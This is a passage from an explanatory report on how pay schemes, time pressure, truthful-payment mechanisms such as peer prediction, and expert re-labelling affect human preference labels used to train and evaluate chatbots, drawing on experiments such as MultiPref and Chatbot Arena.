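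In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) had 307 people judge whether 100 photographs showed building entrances that a wheelchair user could get through. Some received precise rules, some incomplete rules and some only a general standard. Half could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. Accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it, and raters with the bonus took 27% longer per image. The instructions mattered more, with 85.6% accuracy under precise rules and 74.9% under the general standard. Raters with both precise rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7%.

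Part of the rules' advantage is built in, because one of the researchers used those same rules to choose the correct labels. For example, the rules required ramps to have a handrail, which raters who saw only the general standard couldn't have known. This may also be why the bonus had a significant effect only under the precise rules, since raters who don't know what counts as correct can try harder and still choose the wrong label.

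The largest of the three experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), found no higher accuracy among people offered a bonus. The 2,784 participants were asked to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them learned that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra £0.75 on top of £1.95.

Bonus size explains some of the disagreement. The table estimates the bonus a typical worker could expect. For Laux and colleagues, the estimate uses the 77.2% accuracy in their pilot, which gives a worker about a 59% chance of getting at least eight out of ten labels right.

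| Experiment | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus as a share of base pay | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, $1 for finding errors | 47% | 94% | 1.3 more errors found out of 20 |
| Laux and colleagues, £3 for accuracy | 59% | 40% | 1.9 points more accurate |
| Beck and colleagues, £0.75 for the top 10% | 10% | 4% | None |

The average bonus is only a rough guide to workers' incentive to try harder, which depends on how much extra effort improves their chances of earning it. In a contest for the top 10%, most people may decide they can't win however hard they try, which Beck and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. Ho and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem when they offered a bonus that required workers to find every error others had found. That bonus did not clearly work better than no bonus.

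A large bonus also fails if effort can't improve the work. Ho and colleagues offered a $1 bonus to people transcribing short recordings of heavily accented speech. Accuracy without the bonus was only 75.4%, so there was plenty of room for improvement, but none of three bonus schemes raised it. They recommend a pilot with fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better. In the proofreading task, people found 0.42 more errors for each extra minute they spent, while in the transcription task time and accuracy were unrelated. The proofreading result is only a correlation, since more able workers might also be more patient.

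Beck and colleagues' task gave a mixed result on that test. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated across workers, but more time was associated with higher accuracy after adjusting for workers' characteristics. Workers caught 82% of errors where digits were wrong, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Higher pay probably wouldn't have helped them much with the second kind.

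Workers also have to believe that the bonus will arrive. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed people on Mechanical Turk and kept 148 usable responses. Bonuses increased effort according to 73% of these respondents, but some added that this was true only for clients with a good reputation. One said that extremely high pay made people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others took them. Huang and colleagues did not test these self-reports against behaviour. If raters distrusted a bonus, the data would look the same as if the bonus were ineffective, so it is worth asking them afterwards whether they expected to receive it.

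All three bonus experiments scored work against known answers. Herbst measured output, and Guiteras and Jack measured output and sorting quality. None shows whether pay changes which of two acceptable answers people prefer. For preference labels, an experimenter could adapt Ho and colleagues' pilot by checking whether raters who spend longer catch more planted errors. If they don't, better pay is unlikely to help raters catch such errors, though it could still affect choices that depend on taste.

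A bonus also requires some measure of good work, which for preferences usually means rewarding particular answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) did this with real preference data, using two planted comparisons for which a reward model predicted the preferred answer with near certainty. Bonuses can also encourage cheating. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with and without a chatbot, warned that participants might look up answers with Google or ChatGPT to earn a bonus. A rater who asked another chatbot which answer was better would take longer and might agree more with the checker, even though the label would no longer be the rater's own.

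### Separating pay from time pressure

Piece rates reward speed even when there is no timer. In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) had people search graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that a passing planet causes. They paid workers per graph, per dip marked or per unit of time. Earnings were roughly equal, but the payment scheme significantly affected the quality of the work and the time people spent on it.

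Workers could also exploit each pay scheme in a different way. Mao and colleagues imposed a minimum of five seconds per graph so that workers couldn't earn money by clicking through. They allowed at most eight marks per graph to stop people marking everything, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity so that nobody could collect pay for doing nothing. Hourly pay for raters needs a similar inactivity limit, though three minutes would be too short for someone reading two long answers without touching the mouse.

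A flat fee per comparison gives raters the strongest reason to skim the longest items, where skimming leaves out the most text. At $0.50 per comparison and the reading speed assumed earlier, a rater who reads everything earns about $16 an hour on pairs of 200-word answers and $8.50 on pairs of 400-word answers. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between raters, recommends hourly rates based on observed completion times and higher pay for more complex items.

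Quality checks can counteract the pressure to hurry. When Guiteras and Jack penalised workers for badly sorted beans, the workers sorted more accurately but more slowly, and they didn't ask for higher pay. However, a hurried preference is usually harder to recognise than a badly sorted bean.

To test whether a piece rate changes labels by making raters hurry, an experimenter can combine each pay scheme with each time condition. Suppose half of the raters earn $1 per comparison and half earn $15 an hour. Within each half, some set their own pace, some have a two-minute cap, and some must view both answers for exactly four minutes before choosing. At four minutes per comparison, both schemes pay $15 an hour. The table gives invented results for the share picking the longer answer.

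| | Own pace | Two-minute cap | Fixed four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per comparison | 66% | 67% | 59% |
| $15 an hour | 58% | 65% | 58% |

When raters set their own pace, the pay scheme changes the result by 8 points. The cap pushes hourly raters close to the level of the per-comparison raters, who were mostly hurrying already. The fixed display brings the per-comparison raters down to the hourly level. This pattern suggests that the piece rate affects labels almost entirely by making people hurry, and that the developer could correct this by changing either the pay or the pace. If the fixed display had instead produced 65% and 57%, the pay scheme would be affecting labels in some other way, perhaps through how seriously raters took the work.

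Experimenters should randomise both factors after raters have accepted the job, since slow readers might otherwise avoid the groups with per-comparison pay. They also need to account for differences in earnings, because a rater who sets their own pace and takes two minutes per comparison earns $30 an hour under the piece rate, twice the hourly wage. Giving a random part of the hourly group a surprise raise to $30, as Herbst did with his lower offers, would show whether the extra money matters by itself.

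Testing whether the pay gap shrinks takes more labels than testing whether it exists. To detect the gap shrinking from 8 points when raters set their own pace to 1 point with the fixed display, the experiment would need about 1,530 independent labels in each of those four groups. With 20 labels per rater and the same correlation as before, that is about 149 raters per group.

The fixed display time doesn't ensure that raters keep reading. Workers told Huang and colleagues that minimum response times often led them to do something else until the time was up. If raters paid per comparison skimmed for a minute and then watched a video for three, they would still pick the longer answer 66% of the time, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that haste wasn't the cause. The planted errors and window records described earlier would help catch this.

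## Paying for truthful answers when no answer is correct

A bonus for finding spelling errors works because the client knows where the errors are. Nobody can check a choice between two poems about a goldfish in the same way. For such cases, economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes intended to be incentive compatible, which means that a rater expects to earn the most by reporting what they think.

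Flat pay meets this condition only weakly, by giving raters no reason to lie. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes and points out that flat pay gives someone who cares only about money no reason to make an effort. A useful scheme therefore has to reward effort as well as honesty.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays raters when their label matches another rater's. Suppose a match pays 10 cents, and a rater who prefers B expects 70% of the others to choose A. Saying A earns 7 cents on average and saying B earns 3, so honesty costs the rater 4 cents. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture and score if their words match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player is more likely to type that.

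This has the opposite effect to dilution. If 70% of raters prefer A and half of the others say A to earn the bonus, A's share rises to 85% and the fitted Bradley-Terry gap doubles, from about 0.85 to 1.73. The labels also look more reliable, because raters agree more often.

Paying for agreement works if every rater expects most others to share their view. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) treat this as a strong assumption in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. The assumption is reasonable when people are deciding whether a photograph shows a dog, but not for a rater who likes blunt answers and knows most people don't.

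### Test items with known answers

Developers can mix in some comparisons whose answers they already know and pay raters a bonus for getting those right. The other items don't affect the bonus, so a rater with unusual tastes loses nothing by answering them honestly. This works only if any attentive rater would give the expected answer on the test items and raters can't tell which items they are.

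*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* uses a reward model to choose test items from preference data. If the model gives answer A a probability *p* of winning, its certainty is 2 × |p − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 0.98 when *p* is 0.99. The developer takes the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then remove any that look doubtful. On most of the paper's six datasets, the model's predictions matched over 90% of the existing labels for the most certain tenth of pairs.

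If earlier raters favoured long answers, the reward model's most confident predictions may be for pairs in which one answer is much longer. The bonus would then pay new raters for choosing by length, so the experimenter should include test items on which the shorter answer is clearly better.

In another test of the paper's method, 90 people each judged nine pairs, two of which were test items. Half saw test items that looked like the other pairs. For the other half, the same items included a sentence telling them which response to choose. The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining pairs.

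| Test items | Raters who got both right | Raters who got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Stated which response to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised items separated careful raters from careless ones slightly better, by 11 points instead of 7. But that 4-point difference is less than a third of one question per rater, and with 45 people in each half, it could be due to chance. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Raters had to pick the safer response, and the seven remaining pairs had fairly clear answers, so taste mattered little.

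Two test items are also too few to decide a bonus. A rater clicking at random gets both right a quarter of the time, but gets at least nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time. The paper recommends a few tens to a hundred test items, partly because raters can exploit a small set. Even with that many, a rater who suspects that any item could be a test may choose whatever the developer seems to want.

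### Checking raters against their own labels

A developer can show a rater some items twice and pay for consistent labels, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Liu and colleagues compare this with expert inspection of a sample of each rater's work. They estimate that on three preference datasets, even an ideal inspection would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones reasonably well. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to check 10% to 50% of a week's work. On a fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer labels were enough.

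Inspection takes many labels when items are close calls. Suppose that on each item, 70% of careful raters pick A and the expert always picks A. Under the attention model described earlier, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and one who pays attention to 80% of the items agrees 66% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 1,050 inspected labels, at the same error rates as before. If attentive raters change their own label on only 5% of repeats, the two raters are consistent 95% and 86% of the time, and about 64 repeated items are enough to tell them apart.

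The advantage depends on how consistently careful raters answer repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their answer on 32% of repeats. If careful raters changed their answers that often, the consistency rates would be 68% and about 64%, and the check would need about 1,340 repeats, more than the expert inspection.

A more serious weakness is that the scheme assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and hardly has to read anything, so paying for consistency could replace random answers with a systematic bias. Raters could also write down their answers or recognise the repeats. The scheme suits raters with settled preferences, but it penalises a careful rater who finds two answers equally good and chooses differently the second time.

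Liu and colleagues also studied how to pay raters based on the results of such a check. A threshold contract pays a fixed bonus if enough labels are consistent, while a linear contract pays for each consistent label. For a rater who repeats 50 items, the threshold contract might pay $5 for at least 45 consistent labels, and the linear contract might pay 10 cents for each consistent label.

| Improvement in the rater's consistency | Extra expected pay, threshold | Extra expected pay, linear |
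|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 92% | 88 cents | 10 cents |
| From 97% to 99% | 2 cents | 10 cents |

The threshold gives a strong incentive near the cut-off and almost none well above it, so a rater who is well above it can ease off until bad luck could put them below it. Liu and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal in which the company could observe effort directly. With *n* repeated items, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best threshold contract and 1/n under the best linear one. Going from 50 repeats to 200 would cut the loss to roughly 43% of what it was with a threshold and to 25% with linear pay.

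These results come from mathematics and simulations, and they assume that raters dislike risk and choose their effort to suit the contract. If raters cared only about their average pay, a linear contract could reach the ideal no matter how few items the developer checked. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* also favours thresholds because they give the company clearer control over how much care a rater takes.

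### Peer prediction

Peer prediction schemes score a rater's answers against other raters' answers, but try not to reward people for guessing the majority. One well-known scheme subtracts agreement on unrelated items. For a choice between two answers, it works as follows:

1. Two raters, Ann and Ben, label the same items.
2. The software picks an item and gives Ann a point if her label matches Ben's.
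3. It compares Ann's label on that item with Ben's label on a different item, and takes a point away if they match.
4. It repeats this for other pairs of items and averages Ann's score.

If Ann always clicks A, she matches Ben as often on different items as on the same item, so her score is zero. The table shows the expected scores if Ben chooses A on half of the items.

| Ann's tastes and behaviour | Matches on the same item | Matches on different items | Score |
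|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes as Ben, honest | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |
| Any tastes, always clicks A | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Any tastes, clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Opposite tastes to Ben, honest | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Opposite tastes to Ben, reverses every answer | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |

The scheme therefore assumes that raters' judgments tend to agree. Few people disagree with their peers on every item, but a rater who likes blunt answers when the others like polite ones has a reason to lie about every pair in which one answer is blunter and the other more polite. Zhang and colleagues cite later versions that try to allow for different kinds of rater.

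The scheme also assumes that items are interchangeable, meaning that raters' only clue to what others will choose on an item is their own reaction to it. But a person reading two chatbot answers can often tell which one most people would like. If the software shuffles the answers, Ben chooses A on half of the other items, so the amount subtracted is the same whatever Ann says. If she prefers B but expects 70% of people to choose A, she can expect to score +0.2 by saying A and −0.2 by saying B. Her incentive to follow the majority is as strong as if she were paid only for agreeing with Ben.

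Recording labels by a feature of the answers, such as which one is longer, helps in some cases. Suppose raters pick the longer answer on 70% of items, but Ann prefers the shorter one in a particular pair. Her reaction suggests to her that the longer answer is weaker than usual, so she expects only 60% of people to choose it. Her expected score is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for saying "longer" and 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 for saying "shorter". The honest answer now has the higher expected score, although she still expects to be in the minority.

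Another scheme, the peer truth serum, reaches the same result by paying more for matches on rare answers. It divides the reward for a match by how common the answer is overall. In this example, Ann expects to earn 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, for saying "longer" and 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, for saying "shorter". She would go back to saying "longer" if she expected more than 70% of people to choose it.

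*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) gives a payment rule for comparisons that doesn't treat the comparisons as interchangeable. Suppose Ann compares poems A and B, Ben compares a third poem, C, with B, and Carla compares C with A. If Ann prefers A, she has some reason to think that A is strong and B is weak, so she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. If she says A, she gains 2 points if Ben chose C and loses 2 points if Carla chose C. If she expects a 60% chance that Ben chose C and a 40% chance that Carla did, saying A earns her 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 points on average. Saying B reverses the gain and the loss, so it earns her −0.4 on average.

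This suits projects like InstructGPT, which had several outputs for each prompt, but it can require up to six times as many comparisons. It also assumes that all raters give noisy judgments of the same underlying ranking. If Ann prefers A but knows that most people prefer B, she expects the reverse pattern from Ben and Carla, and she can again earn more by lying. Chen and colleagues checked their rule on existing data about sushi and music preferences. The data did not fit their assumptions perfectly, but they report that raters still had a stronger incentive to answer honestly than to lie.

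### Threshold bonuses can undo a truthful scheme

The usual proofs for peer prediction show that raters get the highest average score by being honest, if the other raters are honest too. But the average matters less when a company pays a bonus only for scores above a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of bonus can reward lying.

Suppose 30% of labels go to the shorter answer. Ann and Ben both prefer the shorter answer on 20% of items and the longer one on 60%. Under the peer truth serum, Ann averages about 1.5 points by being honest and 1 point by always saying "shorter". But she gets the maximum score of 3.33 only when she and Ben both say "shorter". If the bonus depends on reaching that maximum on one randomly chosen item, she wins it 20% of the time by being honest and 30% of the time by always saying "shorter".

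Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard called stochastically dominant truthfulness. An honest rater must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. A rater who wants a higher score, for whatever reason, then has no incentive to lie. They found that none of the existing peer prediction schemes they examined meets this standard without strong assumptions.

One solution is to pay raters by lottery. The developer rescales each rater's score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so the rater with the best average score also has the best chance of winning. Pay then depends more on luck and less on effort, but the developer can reduce the role of luck by splitting the items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each.

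Zhang and colleagues also propose enforced agreement, a scheme for questions with two possible answers. The developer fixes how many times each answer should appear, for instance ten times each in 20 items. If Ann says A 14 times, the software switches four of those labels, chosen at random, to B before counting her matches with Ben. She therefore gains nothing by saying A more often just because A is popular. In most of the settings they tested, simply enforcing an even split made scores respond more to effort than the alternatives did.

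Enforced agreement seems to suit preference labels because they have two possible answers, but its proof still assumes that items are interchangeable. When the software shuffles which answer appears as A, a rater who guesses the majority's choice on each item will say A about half the time anyway, so the mechanism will switch almost none of that rater's labels.

### Letting raters have the answer they choose

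A rater has less reason to misreport a preference if they have to live with the result. Raters can bring a problem of their own, such as a difficult email to a landlord, read the opening of two answers, and receive in full only the one they choose. Or they can choose between two complete answers, and the model that wrote the chosen answer handles the rest of the task. Market researchers use a similar method, incentive-aligned conjoint analysis, in which participants may receive a product that matches their stated choices.

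Donation experiments suggest that real consequences can change people's answers a great deal. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec in which people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was binding, and 81% said they would when it wasn't. People like to appear generous, so the effect on preference labels may be much smaller. Still, a rater might choose a long answer full of caveats because it seems responsible, but prefer the short one for their own email.

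The scheme assumes that raters care about the outcome and that the developer wants to measure what raters want for themselves. A rater who wants help with a cruel message may prefer an answer that the developer would reject. The scheme is also a poor way to check facts, since the rater may not know which answer is correct.

Comparing conditions is also harder, because each rater brings different items. The experimenter could instead give all raters the same tasks, such as planning a week of cheap meals, and then give each rater the answer they chose for one task picked at random. With 20 tasks, each choice has only a 5% chance of determining what the rater receives. PRISM had a weak version of this scheme, since the model a participant scored highest at first also wrote the later answers. This gives participants a reason to score honestly only if they know about it.

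### How people responded to such schemes

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to play a game that tested peer prediction. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy from a house that gave them out in unknown proportions. Players then told a clown which kind they had received, and the clown paid them according to how their claims compared with other players'. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims.

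Under one of the payment rules that Gao and colleagues tested, honest players would average $0.91 a round, but players in a group that always claimed the same candy would each earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the candy. When lying together paid more, most players learned to do it. The researchers then tried rules that removed this advantage. Players stopped coordinating on one answer, but they didn't become honest. When the researchers did not use peer prediction, most players told the truth consistently.

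The game was a hard test for peer prediction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that telling the truth took little effort and that players knew the payments but not that honesty could be a stable strategy for everyone. Lehmann adds that many rounds gave them time to learn how to cheat. Raters don't usually see each other's labels after every item, so they would find it harder to coordinate, but they might not need to communicate. If everyone picks the longer answer and the software records labels by position, their labels all match and they earn the maximum of 0.5 under the rule that subtracts unrelated agreement.

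Peer-based pay looks better when finding the answer takes work. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people had to pick the correct one of two boxes and could do an extra, unpaid task to get a clue. People whose pay depended on their peers' answers did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people whose pay depended on the correct answer. Because one box was correct, the experiment is evidence about effort but not about taste.

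Raters may also respond more to how a bonus is described than to its formula. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, asked 1,135 people to name the main emotion in each of ten tweets. About half got easy tweets, and the rest got sarcastic or confusing ones. Everyone earned $0.50 and could earn another $0.10, but the researchers randomly gave each person one of six descriptions of what the bonus rewarded: extra effort, accuracy according to experts, approval by professors, agreement with other workers, or one of two plain-English versions of the peer truth serum.

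On easy tweets, the descriptions made no significant difference. On difficult ones, workers agreed with each other most when the bonus was described as rewarding novel answers that agreed with other workers' answers. The other version of the truth serum, which described them as "surprisingly common", produced less agreement, so the wording mattered even when the underlying idea was the same.

The result is weaker than it first appears. The best wording's advantage over the next-best was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers compared many pairs of wordings. When they used the workers' own pooled labels as the correct answers, the best wording clearly beat only the appeal to effort. Higher agreement may mean that workers read more carefully or tried harder to guess what others would say. The experiment also had no group without a bonus.

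Telling people that they will earn more by being honest can also affect their answers. Researchers often do this with the Bayesian truth serum because its formula, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, is hard to explain. Lehmann concludes that the statement itself reliably makes answers more accurate. In Weaver and Prelec's donation experiment, it lowered the hypothetical figure from 77% to 47%, close to the real 44%. In Barrage and Lee's study, it lowered support only from 81% to 66%, still far above 40%. Lehmann also warns that the claim may be untrue, since honesty maximises pay only if everyone else is honest and the scheme's assumptions hold.

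### Using a scheme as an experimental arm

To test whether truthful payment changes preference labels, an experimenter can randomise raters after hiring, as in other pay experiments. Because a request for honesty can affect answers by itself, the experiment needs at least three arms:

- flat pay with the usual instructions;
- flat pay with a request for honest, careful answers;
- the payment scheme with the same request and an explanation of how the bonus works.

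Raters on flat pay should receive an extra sum equal to the average bonus, so that the arms differ in how raters earn their pay, not in how much they earn. The experimenter can give raters a short quiz to check that they understand the rules, as Gao and colleagues did, but should keep those who fail in the main analysis.

Suppose A's share is 62% under flat pay with the request and 70% under the payment scheme. The scheme has changed the labels, but 70% isn't necessarily closer to what raters think. Suppose also that 80% of careful raters prefer A. The share would then rise this much if raters judged two thirds of items carefully instead of 40%. But it would also rise this much if raters were no more careful and about a fifth of those who would have said B said A to match their peers. Greater care and guessing the majority both enlarge majorities, so we can't tell from the choice shares which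 one caused the rise.

Planted errors can help to distinguish raters who chose an answer to match other people from those who chose it after reading carefully. Another check is to tell raters, after they have labelled a randomly chosen item, that it won't count towards the bonus and that they may change their answer. Someone who said A only to match other people can now switch to B without losing any of the bonus, while someone who chose A after reading carefully has no reason to switch. Raters on flat pay should get the same chance to revise, because some people will change their minds when they get a second look.

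If the labels don't differ between arms, raters on flat pay may already have been honest and careful. Alternatively, raters may have been equally careless in every arm because they didn't understand or trust the bonus. The quiz results and the number of planted errors that raters caught would help show which explanation is more likely.

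## Having experts re-label the crowd's judgments

Developers often check preference labels by asking experts to judge some of the same items. If the experts disagree with the crowd, meaning raters hired without special qualifications, that alone does not show that the crowd was hurried or careless, or that working conditions caused the disagreement. Experts usually differ from the crowd in several ways at once. They know more about the subject, earn more, take longer over each item and have more training, and they may also want different things from a chatbot.

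### Choosing the items and collecting the labels

The experimenter should draw items at random from everything the crowd has labelled. Suppose three crowd raters judged each of 1,000 pairs and split two to one on 400 of them. If experts reject the crowd's majority on 40% of those pairs and 10% of the other 600, they reject it on 22% overall. An experimenter who sent them only the disputed pairs would report 40%. Experts can still judge extra disputed pairs, as long as the experimenter weights the results to match the original share of disputed pairs.

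Experts shouldn't see the crowd's labels, since they might defer to them or go looking for faults. They should also use the same instructions and interface as the crowd. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had six trained raters at Google choose between summaries of web articles. The raters' average agreement (kappa) was 0.59 with their usual interface and 0.46 with a new one that let them highlight words and rank several summaries. The researchers changed the task along with the interface, and the raters had used the old version for six months, so the cause of the drop is unclear. If a crowd had used the old version and experts the new one, the difference could easily have been mistaken for an effect of expertise.

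Each item needs at least two experts. With only one, the experimenter can't tell whether the crowd disagrees with experts in general or just with that person. Researchers often use a single expert even for tasks with right and wrong answers. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (Ørting, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) lists at least a dozen studies, out of 57, that compared the crowd with one expert.

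The experts should label separately, because conferring will make their views seem more settled than they are. Gooding and colleagues recount that in an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on 95% after discussing them.

Finally, the experimenter should allow ties and store every label with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. A forced choice makes indifference look like a preference, and a stored average can't show who disagreed with whom.

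### Carelessness or different tastes

*VisionArena* (2024) describes a website where people compare models' answers to questions about images. Three experts, all PhD students, judged 100 of the comparisons that users had already judged. Excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. The 5-point gap could mean that users were less careful or that they had different tastes.

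The missing figure is how often users agree with each other. Suppose a share 0.5 + d of experts picks answer A on some item. Two experts then agree with probability 0.5 + 2d². If users have the same tastes but flip a coin on some items, which is the dilution model described earlier, their share is 0.5 + qd. Averaging over items gives a simple relationship between the three agreement rates:

(user–expert − 0.5)² = (expert–expert − 0.5) × (user–user − 0.5)

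With the *VisionArena* figures, the left side is 0.22² and the first bracket on the right is 0.27, so two users should agree about 68% of the time. If they agreed 75% of the time instead, coin-flipping couldn't explain the shortfall, and users and experts must have had different tastes on some items. The calculation assumes that *q* is the same for every user and item. With 100 comparisons, each rate is also uncertain by several points. The method requires at least two crowd labels per item, but websites of this kind normally collect only one.

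### What else differs when experts judge

Having experts re-label comparisons can change the working conditions as well as the level of expertise, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) shows. The paper describes a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The researchers had two graduate students judge a random sample of these comparisons without seeing the visitors' votes. The students had to check facts with a search engine and spent an average of three to five minutes on each comparison.

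Visitors agreed with the students on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while the students agreed with each other on 90% in one set and 79% in the other. The students also favoured the stronger model more often. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the visitors' votes and 89% and 87% of the students'. The researchers attribute most of the gap between visitors and students to visitors' mistakes, especially overlooked factual errors. That is plausible, but the study can't show whether visitors lacked the knowledge to spot the errors or would have found them if asked to spend four minutes checking. The visitors were also unpaid and had written the prompts themselves, so they may have known better than the students what they wanted.

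*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) matched the experts' procedure more closely to the public's. Visitors to its site compared animations of moving dots that language models had produced to imitate people and animals in motion. Two experts then judged 150 sampled comparisons using the same rating method, again without seeing the public's votes. The public agreed with the experts on 84% to 89% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on about 95%. The model o3 won 62% of the public's votes against one rival, 63% of one expert's and 65% of the other's. The experts were language model researchers, a background that doesn't obviously help in judging whether moving dots look like a person walking.

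### MultiPref and *Whose Gold?*

The MultiPref dataset, which Miranda and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowd raters and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle.

MultiPref's experts had a graduate degree in a relevant field, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Diverging Preferences* that MultiPref recruited its raters through Prolific and screened them by education. Other projects were stricter. *ExpertQA* (2023) required formal education in the field and at least three years of work in it, and paid $15 an hour, with bonuses when the work took longer than expected. A graduate who has never worked in the field could therefore count as an expert in MultiPref but not in ExpertQA.

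*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares MultiPref's two groups of raters. Jha doesn't report what either group earned or how long they took, so the comparison can't separate expertise from working conditions. Jha plans to release the code once a venue accepts the paper.

The main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd raters agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs. On 9.2% they named opposite winners, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Jha points out that this contradicts the original MultiPref paper's assumption that raters within a group don't vary.

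Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because requiring agreement within each group selects the easier comparisons. It is a floor for how often labels conflict, but it may overstate how much the groups' views differ, because two pairs of raters from the same group would sometimes conflict too. If 80% of all raters prefer A on every item and nobody calls a tie, two randomly chosen pairs of raters will each agree internally 46% of the time. In 11% of those cases, the two pairs will choose opposite answers, even though all the raters came from the same population.

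MultiPref's labels allow a check that Jha doesn't report, using the items on which the four raters split two against two. If the groups are interchangeable, each expert is equally likely to match any of the other three raters on these items, so the two experts should oppose the two crowd raters on a third of them. Jha's 23.6% amounts to about 681 items on which the experts oppose the crowd, so if the groups are interchangeable, there should be about 1,360 others on which one expert and one crowd rater oppose the other two. A much smaller number would show that the groups differ in their views or their care.

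A second comparison in the paper also suggests caution. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 80 questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge the answers as experts. Some of the benchmark's authors also judged them. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, Jha found that the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups would normally count as experts, yet they conflicted about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd.

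Some evidence suggests that the MultiPref groups do differ. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the same pairs, and all three models' verdicts matched the crowd's more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Those figures exclude pairs on which a model's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. When Jha included all pairs, as planned for the main estimate, the gaps were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero.

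### Why the rule for ties matters

Each group has only two raters, so when they disagree there is no majority, and the researcher needs a rule for which label to record. Jha tried several rules. In the table, "A, then B, then tie" means that when the two labels differ, the researcher records A if either rater chose it, and B otherwise.

| What the researcher records when a group's two labels differ | Groups' labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
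|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; only items with two unanimous groups count | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| A tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The same labels produce opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose one expert picks A, the other picks B, and both crowd raters pick B. Three of the four people picked B, but under the third rule the experts' label is A, so the item counts as a reversal. This happens often because B labels outnumber A labels by 1.78 to 1 in MultiPref. If the researcher records the experts' split as a tie instead, the item can't count as a reversal.

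Agreement rates for single labels also depend on ties. In *VisionArena*, agreement between users and experts falls from 72% to 56% when ties count, and agreement between experts falls from 77% to 59%. Kaufmann and colleagues report that ties make up 26% of MultiPref's labels when very long answers are excluded. An experimenter should decide how to treat ties before seeing the data and report results with and without them. Comparing each answer's share of the individual labels, with a tie counted as half a vote for each answer, is often simpler than comparing group majorities.

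### Stable rankings and unstable labels

The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowd's. This is limited evidence of reliability, because switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and most neighbouring models were less than 3 points apart. Jha estimates that the two closest models, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places.

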